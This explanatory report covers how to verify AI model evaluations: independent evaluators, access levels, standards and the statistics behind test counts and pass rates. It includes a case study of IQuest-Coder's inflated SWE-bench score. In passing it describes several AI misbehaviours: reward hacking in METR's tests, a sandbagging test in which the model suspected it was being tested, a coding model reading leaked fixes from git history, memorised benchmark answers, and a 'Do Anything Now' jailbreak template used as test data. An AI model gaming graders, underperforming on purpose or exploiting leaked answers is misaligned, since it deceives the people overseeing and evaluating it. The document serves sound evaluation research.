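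Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's closed models and showed that a model's name guarantees little about which system is answering. OpenAI returned a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which it said identified the configuration used. Over two months in 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Some of these names included a fixed date, and researchers often treat such names as unchanging versions. A new fingerprint might reflect only different hardware or software, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the fingerprint means.

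A host could show which weights it is using by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that reports the digest of the loaded weights. Because an open-weight model's files are public, customers can compute the expected digest themselves and compare it with the report. But the host has to cooperate and pay for the extra engineering. Without its help, outsiders can only compare the hosted model's answers with those of a reference copy. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that this comparison gives a probability instead of proof, and that a host who recognises the test questions can prepare for them.

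Private tests are the most relevant case for Example-7B's safety claim. An outside auditor could download the weights and run 2,000 secret prompts on its own machine, but readers would have to trust its reported result. If the auditor used a trusted execution environment (TEE), readers could confirm that the run took place, that it used the same weights they have, and that it produced 0 failures under a harness they can inspect. They still couldn't see the prompts, so they would have to trust the auditor that the test was demanding.

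## The case for independent evaluators

Even with a proof that Example-7B passed 2,000 secret prompts, readers still have to trust whoever wrote them. People who favour independent evaluation worry most about that person, so they want someone outside the developer's control to write the prompts.

A developer can produce a misleading safety result without lying. Its staff choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, whether a partial refusal counts as a failure, and when to stop testing, and they work for a company that wants to release the model on time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a deadline. Each choice may look reasonable, yet all of them may favor a pass. An outside evaluator with nothing to gain from a pass has less reason to favor one, and may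 know about dangers that the developer's staff haven't considered. British and American government testers, for example, have found safety problems that developers then fixed before releasing their models.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Example-7B is safe enough for their purpose, and that the developer would publish a clean result for 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. After reading a clean result, the reader should believe

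P(safe | clean result) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

A clean safety result is worth something only if the party that published it would probably have found and published a bad one. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an outside evaluator would publish a clean result for 95% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. A clean result then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 90% (0.95 / 1.05). These percentages are invented, but the point holds for any others.

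### What independence consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires evaluators to be free from the developer's influence and from undue influence by whoever supplies their computers, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to keep operating from year to year. An organisation can meet some of these requirements and not others, so a reader who sees "independently tested" in a release note still needs to check which of them the evaluator meets.

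An evaluator's independence depends most obviously on its funding. The non-profit evaluator METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to their models. Whether a payer can stop paying after a bad result probably matters more than who the payer is. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but treat a company's free computing credits as only partly under its control. By the same reasoning, a fee from Example-7B's developer would compromise the evaluator's independence less if the developer paid it in full before the tests began.

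It is easy to misread who chose a test, because people can contribute to one without deciding much about it. In a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence.

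Example-7B's developer might similarly hire outside experts to write the prompts but decide for itself what counts as a failure. The release note could then truthfully mention outside experts.

Whoever runs the model during a test can see the questions, and may be able to swap the model or cut off access. This is a serious problem for closed models, which normally run on the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that readers can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. Some developers of closed models are working on this. In a post quoted in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff describe an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An evaluator of an open-weight model can get the same privacy by downloading the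 model and running it offline.

Then there is the power to block publication. A developer's veto does less harm to a single published result than one might expect. If an evaluator would pass only 10% of unsafe models, a pass that reaches the public is still good evidence, because the developer blocks only the failures. The trouble starts when the developer can hire again. If five evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one does so is

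1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A safe model would almost certainly get at least one pass. If the developer publishes one pass and withholds the other reports, the reader's confidence should fall from 90% to about 71%, but the reader can't tell that the other reports exist. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from choosing whichever auditor is most favourable. Edits to a report are harder to spot, because a developer can soften the summary without changing any numbers.

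Other ties include shares in the developer, past and future jobs there, and consulting work. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but readers of an AVERI report should still know about them. He and his co-authors would make it mandatory to disclose financial relationships and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. Readers still have to decide how much to discount a result when a conflict is disclosed, because the conflict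 remains.

### What a sound evaluation needs

An independent evaluator can still be wrong. HELM had no stake in Pythia's score, and it published an undeserved zero.

A report first needs to identify exactly what the evaluator tested. For Example-7B, that means giving the digests of the weights, tokenizer and chat template, along with the settings, the harness and any filter around the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about a company's live system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing it. A result for a downloaded file stays valid much longer, though it is weak evidence about the next version.

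The report should also state which claim the test was meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold up, and that it does better than another model. Each needs a different setup. A comparison needs the same conditions for both models, and a test of safeguards needs the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. "2,000 tests, 0 failures" sounds like a claim about safeguards, so polite requests for dangerous information would be a weak test of it.

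Finding out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation, takes effort and computing power. It includes using better prompts, suitable tools, more attempts and longer answers. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have understated the danger, and even the higher result is only a lower bound on what the models can do.

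OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through its own coding program, Codex. This is a sensible minimum, because ordinary users are likely to use Codex too. But a developer's advice on elicitation shouldn't limit what evaluators try.

The test items should be new to the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in 2026 that runs volunteers' models on unpublished data in an isolated environment. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk of contamination. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve sets of prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so it can rotate them. But other people can't rerun a secret test, so an evaluator might publish old items as it replaces them.

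Evaluators should fix their plan before they see any results, because even an evaluator with no stake in the developer's success may benefit from its failure. An alarming finding brings attention and perhaps donations. The plan should list the tests, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the reasons for excluding an answer. The evaluator can post a cryptographic hash of the plan in a public log and publish the plan later.

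Excluding some of a model's successes can change a result substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. METR had good reason to exclude them, but readers need both numbers to see how much that decision changed the estimate.

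Evaluators should also report an uncertainty range with each score and say how they calculated it. In its publication AI 800-3, NIST analysed results for 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the AI. In many cases, this method estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

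Logs let other people check the evaluator's interpretation. OpenAI describes a test by the evaluator Apollo for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might lead to retraining or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. A report with only the scores would have left out that the records of the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples, which makes the result less reassuring.

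Some logs are too dangerous to publish in full. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold details such as chemical weapons datasets or working jailbreaks. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* still recommends publishing as much as possible by default, so that others can repeat the evaluation where feasible.

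Finally, the developer should have a chance to correct errors but should not get a veto. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to point out factual mistakes, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. An evaluator might send Example-7B's developer a draft and allow ten days for comments. If the developer shows that the evaluator used the wrong chat template, the evaluator reruns the test. If the developer asks to drop a category of prompts because the failures look bad, the evaluator refuses and prints the objection beside the result. A short delay to fix a security hole is also reasonable if it has an end date.

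### Access before release

Nobody needs the developer's permission to test an open-weight model after its release. Researchers who test closed models may lose their accounts or face legal threats, and they usually can't inspect the models' internal workings. With an open-weight model, they can examine all the weights and retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

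If outside researchers find something dangerous in an open-weight model after its release, it's too late to take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads. OpenAI could have stopped offering the files, but people would have kept using and sharing their copies. Users can also remove any filter that comes with an open-weight model.

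So the tests whose results might change the decision to release have to happen first, and for those the evaluator does need permission. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, and gets minimal information about the model.
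- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and substantial information.
- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a large jump in abilities. This scale makes sense for closed models, but before an open-weight release there is a strong argument for AL3 whenever the stakes justify testing, because everyone will have full access to the weights on release day. An evaluator who can only send prompts is testing a more restricted product than the public will get.

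The usual objection to AL3 is that an evaluator might leak the weights or trade secrets. A developer that plans to publish the weights has less to lose, though a leak would still take away its option not to publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of everything the evaluator does, and, where necessary, work on the developer's premises. Evaluators can't tell from the weights what data the developer removed or which tests it ran internally, so they may still need a confidentiality agreement to learn about these.

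Time is often the tighter limit. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days. A week is enough to run an existing test but hardly enough to design a new one, notice that the harness is broken and start again.

Developers can also get some of the benefit by releasing in stages. Example-7B's developer could offer the model through its own servers for a month, watch how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. Whichever approach the developer takes, the evaluator should publish the digests of the files it tested. Otherwise the developer could change the files at the last minute, or upload the wrong ones as IplanRio says it did, and the evaluation would describe a different model from the one released.

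### Standards and laws

Most of the rules in this area are voluntary. AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the working conditions of outside evaluators. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists AEF-1 as version 1, updated on 4 December 2025. Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs enough technical access for the question at hand (at least the freedom to send the model any prompt), enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. These conditions are close to the parts of independence above, but Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use AEF-1 to judge one evaluation, not whether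 it could get the same conditions again next year.

NIST's AI 800-2 is about running automated benchmarks well, whoever runs them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as an initial public draft for voluntary adoption, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The draft starts with defining the objective and choosing a benchmark that fits it. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, arguing that accuracy alone isn't enough. The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also starts with objectives in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

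STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting evaluations, and its first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares it with three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, before STREAM came out. A developer could satisfy every item on such a checklist with tests it ran itself, so STREAM helps readers judge an evaluation but doesn't make it independent.

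*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures for handling flaws that outsiders find: a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. The last is especially relevant to open-weight models, because one flaw may exist in thousands of modified copies whose owners the original developer does not know. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop on similar topics, where the keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised how companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

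The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and its exemption for open-source models doesn't cover them. The EU's code of practice describes one way to comply, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues complain, the code doesn't say what "appropriate" means in practice, and their three levels of access are meant to fill that gap.

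| Document | Subject | Status | Binding on open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Working conditions for outside evaluators | Voluntary standard | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running benchmark tests | Draft for voluntary use | No |
| STREAM | Reporting chemical and biological tests | Voluntary checklist | No |
| *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* | Reporting flaws and protecting those who find them | Research proposal | No |
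| EU code of practice | Managing systemic risk, including access for outside evaluators | Voluntary, for companies that sign | Only as a commitment by those that sign |
| EU AI Act | Evaluating systemic risk | Law | Yes, for the most advanced models |

The EU AI Act would almost certainly not require Example-7B's developer to evaluate systemic risk. That duty covers only the most advanced models, and the act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 7 billion weights would reach the threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use for a model this small.

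If a release note mentions American state legislation, such as Illinois SB 315 or California AB 1405, readers should check whether the legislation is in force, whether its duties fall on developers or auditors, and whether the developer is large enough for it to apply.

Independent evaluation is also rare in other countries' rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 involved self-assessment and 30 allowed for independent third-party assessment, though some offered a choice between the two. The independent checks were mostly in financial supervision and data protection, where they existed before they were applied to AI.

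### Objections

Outside evaluation takes money and staff time, and developers tend to want it only in some cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may lack staff experienced enough to supervise an evaluator, and suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time. One good evaluation of an open-weight model can serve everyone who downloads the files, so the cost per user may be tiny. Deciding who pays is harder, because each user would prefer that someone else did.

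Evaluators may go easy on the companies they depend on, even without censorship, because an evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to phrase its findings gently. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Pooling would weaken the tie between any one developer and its evaluator. But the forum's members are the companies under evaluation, so the fund would need trustees who don't answer to them. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

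Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is less of a problem with open weights. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report on Example-7B can still download the model, so the developer has leverage only over access to the next release.

Governments can pay for their own testing, but they have their own interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and President Trump has also directed it to collaborate with leading American developers. These interests are a reason to want CAISI's methods and logs, and preferably a second test by someone from another country, though they don't show that its results are wrong. Because the weights are open, the second tester doesn't need permission from either government or the developer.

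The burden on small developers is probably the most serious objection. A large company can spare a team to work with evaluators for a month, but three graduate students with a fine-tuned model can't. But if evaluation is purely voluntary, careful developers pay for it while less careful competitors make the same claims without being evaluated.

*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies the principle of proportionality, which already binds EU regulators. Under this principle, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it achieves a minimum level of effectiveness for a legitimate aim. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougán and colleagues argue that regulators still lack methods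 for applying these tests to AI evaluations, and that the results could as easily be too weak as too strict.

The principle leads to different conclusions for different lines of Example-7B's release note. Requiring an outside test of the 81% coding score before release would probably be unnecessary, because publishing the settings would let anyone check the score afterwards with little burden on the developer. The case is stronger for testing before release whether the model can help with biological weapons, because a later check can't undo the harm. Whether requiring that test would be balanced depends on how likely a model of this size is to have such abilities. A regulator could start with a short screening test and require a full evaluation only if the model did well on it. The French national institute for AI evaluation similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to work out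 first what decision the result will inform.

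## What test counts and pass rates measure

According to Example-7B's release note, the developer saw no failures in 2,000 safety tests, and the model solved 405 of 500 coding tasks. Even if everything in the note is true, readers could draw the wrong conclusions because it doesn't describe the tests or how far the results apply to anything else.

### What counts as one test

People use "test" for different things. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. A format check might confirm that an answer is valid JSON, a common data format. A safety prompt is a request the model should refuse or handle carefully. A developer could run 2,000 of any of these and truthfully report "2,000 tests".

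A test count can be ambiguous even within one benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes with two sets of unit tests. One set fails until somebody fixes the bug, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A model solves the task only if its fix passes every test in both sets. A developer that counted unit tests instead of tasks could report a much larger number of passes, many of them for features that already worked.

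A reader needs to know what one test was, who wrote it, what counted as a pass, and who or what graded it. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives all four for IQuestLab's coding models. Each test is one prompt from one of seven public sets. These include 1,483 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 300 malicious prompts that use a "Do Anything Now" template, which contains instructions to act as an AI without rules. On six of the sets a pass is a refusal, and another AI model, WildGuard, classifies each answer as a refusal or not. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those six, so the seventh set, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that the model has to answer.

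Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. IQuestLab's 40-billion-parameter "Thinking" model refused 97.7% of the prompts in the Do Anything Now set but only 58.6% of those in Do-Not-Answer. A less open developer could have published only the 97.7%. The averaging method also affects the result. Across the six sets of harmful prompts, the model's average refusal rate was 83.5% if each set counts equally and 79.8% if each prompt does.

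Graders also make mistakes. If Example-7B's developer graded answers with a program that searched for the words "I can't help with that", an answer that opened with those words and then gave full instructions would pass.

### Zero failures in 2,000 tests

Suppose the model has a probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails 0.15% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 2,000 tests without a failure. Any higher rate would make a clean result less likely, so 0.15% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n tests, this bound is approximately 3/n unless n is small. After a clean result, a company that expects a million similar requests still can't rule out about 1,500 failures. SZL Holdings' 5 out of 5 is much weaker evidence, since a model that failed 45% of the time would have a 5% chance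 of matching it.

The tests may not be independent, though. Suppose the developer wrote 40 templates and made 50 near-copies of each, for example by changing the name of the chemical in a request for instructions. A model that refuses one copy will probably refuse the rest. The effective number of tests is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of copies per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two copies. If ρ is 0, the copies are independent, and if it is 1, they always give the same result.

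| Correlation between copies (ρ) | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 339 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

Even a weak correlation between copies of a template makes the upper bound on the failure rate about six times higher. If copies always behave alike, the 2,000 tests provide no more evidence than 40 would, and the model might fail on 7% of new templates.

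A reader can't work out ρ from Example-7B's results, because 2,000 passes don't show whether failures would cluster. To tell which row of the table applies, they need the prompts. They could then run a weaker model that fails some of the tests and see whether its failures come from the same few templates.

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the upper bound for independent tests rises from 0.15% to 0.25%. If it can't recognise failures at all, a clean result provides no evidence about the failure rate.

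Finally, the bound covers only requests similar to the test prompts, each sent once. Attackers look for unusual prompts and try them repeatedly. If one of the 2,000 prompts gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, sending it once will probably not reveal the problem, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### How much of the 81% could be luck

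The usual 95% margin for a pass rate p on n tasks is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 81% of 500 tasks is 3.4 points. The model's pass rate on similar tasks could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 77.6% to 84.4%.

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, which they rarely are. All of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in well-known code. The margin of error doesn't cover how a model would do on a company's private software. Tasks from the same project may also resemble each other, which would make the effective sample size smaller than 500.

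Rerunning the same 500 tasks usually changes the result less than this margin suggests. Suppose Example-7B always solves 355 of them, never solves 45, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100. It would solve 405 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point.

Suppose the developer does ten runs and publishes the best. For results that vary in this way, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer could expect to report 82.5% for a model that averages 81%. If the published 81% is itself the best of ten, the real average is probably near 79.5%. Extra runs soon add little, and even the best of 100 would be only about 2.5 points above the mean. A developer gains more by trying ten different prompts or settings. If those results had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would be about 4.6 points above their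 mean.

Choosing the best answer to each task raises the score much more than choosing the best whole run. If the developer counted a task as solved whenever any of ten attempts succeeded, Example-7B would solve nearly all of the 100 uncertain tasks and score 91%. A user with a new bug couldn't get that performance, because they wouldn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to identify a successful attempt.

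A user can, however, have a second model, called a verifier, pick the most promising attempt. The model card for *SWE-Lego*, a pair of open-weight coding models based on Qwen3, lists two SWE-bench Verified scores for the 32-billion-parameter version: 52.6% with one attempt and 58.8% when a verifier picks from 16. Both scores are legitimate, but a user who wants the higher one needs far more computing. SWE-bench's full leaderboard mixes systems that make several attempts with simpler ones, so a reader can't assume that two scores on it took the same amount of computing.

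Results for individual tasks also help when comparing two models. Suppose a rival solves 395 tasks, ten fewer than Example-7B. If Example-7B solved 35 tasks that the rival missed, and the rival solved 25 that Example-7B missed, the lead is about as surprising as 35 heads in 60 coin flips, which is not very surprising. If those counts were 11 and 1, the totals could be the same, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

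### How IQuest-Coder's score fell by 26 tasks

None of these calculations would have revealed the mistake behind IQuest-Coder's first score. IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the models on 1 January 2026 and claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, or 407 of the 500 tasks. That score would have put an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters ahead of every competitor in IQuestLab's later comparison table, where the highest score is 80.9%, for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5.

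Each task runs in a container, which holds the project's code from before the fix and the software needed to run it. Git, a tool programmers use to record every change to a project, stores this history in a folder called `.git`. According to AiCybr, this folder in IQuestLab's outdated containers still held the human programmers' fixes, which a model that can run commands can read.

IQuestLab had published transcripts of its runs, and outsiders reading them noticed the model looking up future changes. IQuestLab then reran the benchmark in the official environment and got 76.2%, or 381 tasks. AiCybr was reporting the corrected score by 4 January. Publishing the transcripts suggests an honest mistake, since a developer that knew about the cheating would have had good reason to keep them private. But IQuestLab could have found the problem before the release by reading enough of them.

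The difference of 26 tasks doesn't mean that the model cheated on exactly 26. It may have looked up some answers that it could have worked out anyway, and chance would have changed a few results in the second run. The 95% margin couldn't have revealed the problem, because it allows for luck in the choice of tasks but not for answers left in the test environment. The margin around 81.4% runs from 78.0% to 84.8%, which excludes the corrected score.

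The corrected model card is still unclear in places. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family*, the card on the download page for the 40B-Instruct model, now gives 76.2% and links to a clarification, but doesn't mention the old score. The 76.2% belongs to a different version, 40B-Loop-Instruct, which processes its input through the same layers twice. Yang and colleagues report 70.4% for 40B-Instruct. The gap is much wider on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, where the card lists the Loop-Thinking version's 81.1% and 40B-Instruct scored 46.9%. The card presents these as results for the model family, so it isn't exactly false, but someone who downloads the model from that page could easily expect far too much from it.

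### When the model has seen the answers before

IQuest-Coder found answers during the test. A model can also score too highly in a clean container if its training data included the answers, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its problems and solutions come from public projects that many developers use as training data.

OpenAI became suspicious when its closed model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. The model apparently used information about later versions of Django to predict what the tests would check.

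OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task description, the human fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out task details that the model being questioned shouldn't have had. One judge model rated the responses, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

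Some of OpenAI's examples are more convincing than others. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the changed lines of code, which is hard to explain except by memorization. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from an ordinary copy of Astropy without seeing the solution.

OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, though it didn't estimate how many points this added to any score. The effect could be large. If Example-7B had memorised the solutions to 150 of its 500 coding tasks, it would have solved only 255 of the other 350, or 73%.

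Developers try to filter test items out of their training data. Yang and colleagues searched theirs for passages that matched test items or nearly duplicated them. Filtering was especially important for IQuest-Coder because its training data included the change histories of code repositories, and the solution to every SWE-bench task is a change in one of these histories.

Readers of an open-weight release can test the developer's claim that the filter worked by questioning the downloaded model, as OpenAI did. If the model reproduces a solution, it was almost certainly trained on it. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because training on a solution can help a model that can't repeat it word for word.

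### Benchmarks that mark answers wrongly

A model can also lose points for correct work. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of these problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

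The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One task is to change pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests try to load a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The other seven faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

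If no correct solution could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model might score higher by guessing the right function name. When scores are already around 81%, a gain of two or three points could easily come from lucky guesses or memorised solutions instead of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for this reason. It competes with the other developers whose scores it questioned, but its post includes examples that anyone can check against the public code.

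OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that accept bad solutions are more likely to be among the 362 tasks it didn't audit. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looks for bad solutions that pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) METR had project maintainers review solutions from five models, all of which had passed the automatic tests, as they would any other proposal. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

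METR also had the maintainers review the original human fixes, to measure how often they reject work that a project had accepted. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether the models' code was poor or the reviewers were strict. A maintainer may also reject working code because it is hard to read, so a rejection doesn't always mean the bug is still there. METR counted every solution that failed the automatic tests as a rejection, so its study couldn't identify good solutions that the tests had wrongly failed.

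OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

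Some of these tasks had the same faults as those in SWE-bench Verified, but others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks and failing 144. Even if every task it failed was broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents confirmed as broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249. Some of these passes may be real solutions, but others may be incomplete fixes, lucky guesses or memorised answers. A reader therefore can't correct a score for broken tasks by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

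### Which checks would reveal these faults

The table compares four checks a reader might rely on. A plain rerun uses the developer's tasks, containers and scoring code, and a newly written test uses unpublished tasks.

| Fault | Signature | Attested run | Plain rerun | Newly written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | Missed | Caught, if readers insist on a valid report | Caught, if the invented score is far from the real one | Suspected if the model does much worse |
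| Best of several runs | Missed | Missed, unless the developer had to register every run | Usually caught after enough reruns | Missed |
| Near-copies counted as separate tests | Missed | Missed | Caught only if someone reads the prompts | May expose failures that the copies missed |
| Answers left in the container | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless someone reads the transcripts | Caught, if the new container is clean |
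| Contamination | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the tasks are newer than the training data |
| Tests that mark answers wrongly | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless someone reads the answers | Caught only if the new grading is better |

A signature reveals none of these faults, and an attested run would have certified IQuest-Coder's 81.4%. The processor's report could also have included the faulty container's digest, but that would have helped only people who already knew about the fault.

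Rerunning a benchmark unchanged is good at catching invented scores and lucky runs. It repeats the other faults, and an exact match may make readers more confident in a misleading score. Someone rerunning IQuest-Coder in the old containers would probably have got about 81% again. Reading transcripts is slower than comparing two percentages, but it can expose a model that looks up answers or a grader that accepts bad ones.

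New tests are the best check for contamination, and CAISI has private benchmarks. A lower score on new tests could mean that contamination inflated the old score or that the new tests are harder. If Example-7B fell from 81% on the old coding tasks to 65% on new ones, testers could separate the two explanations by running several other models on both sets. If the others lost about five points, harder tasks would explain only part of Example-7B's 16-point drop, and contamination would be a likely explanation for the rest.

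## Whether developers' scores hold up when others run the tests

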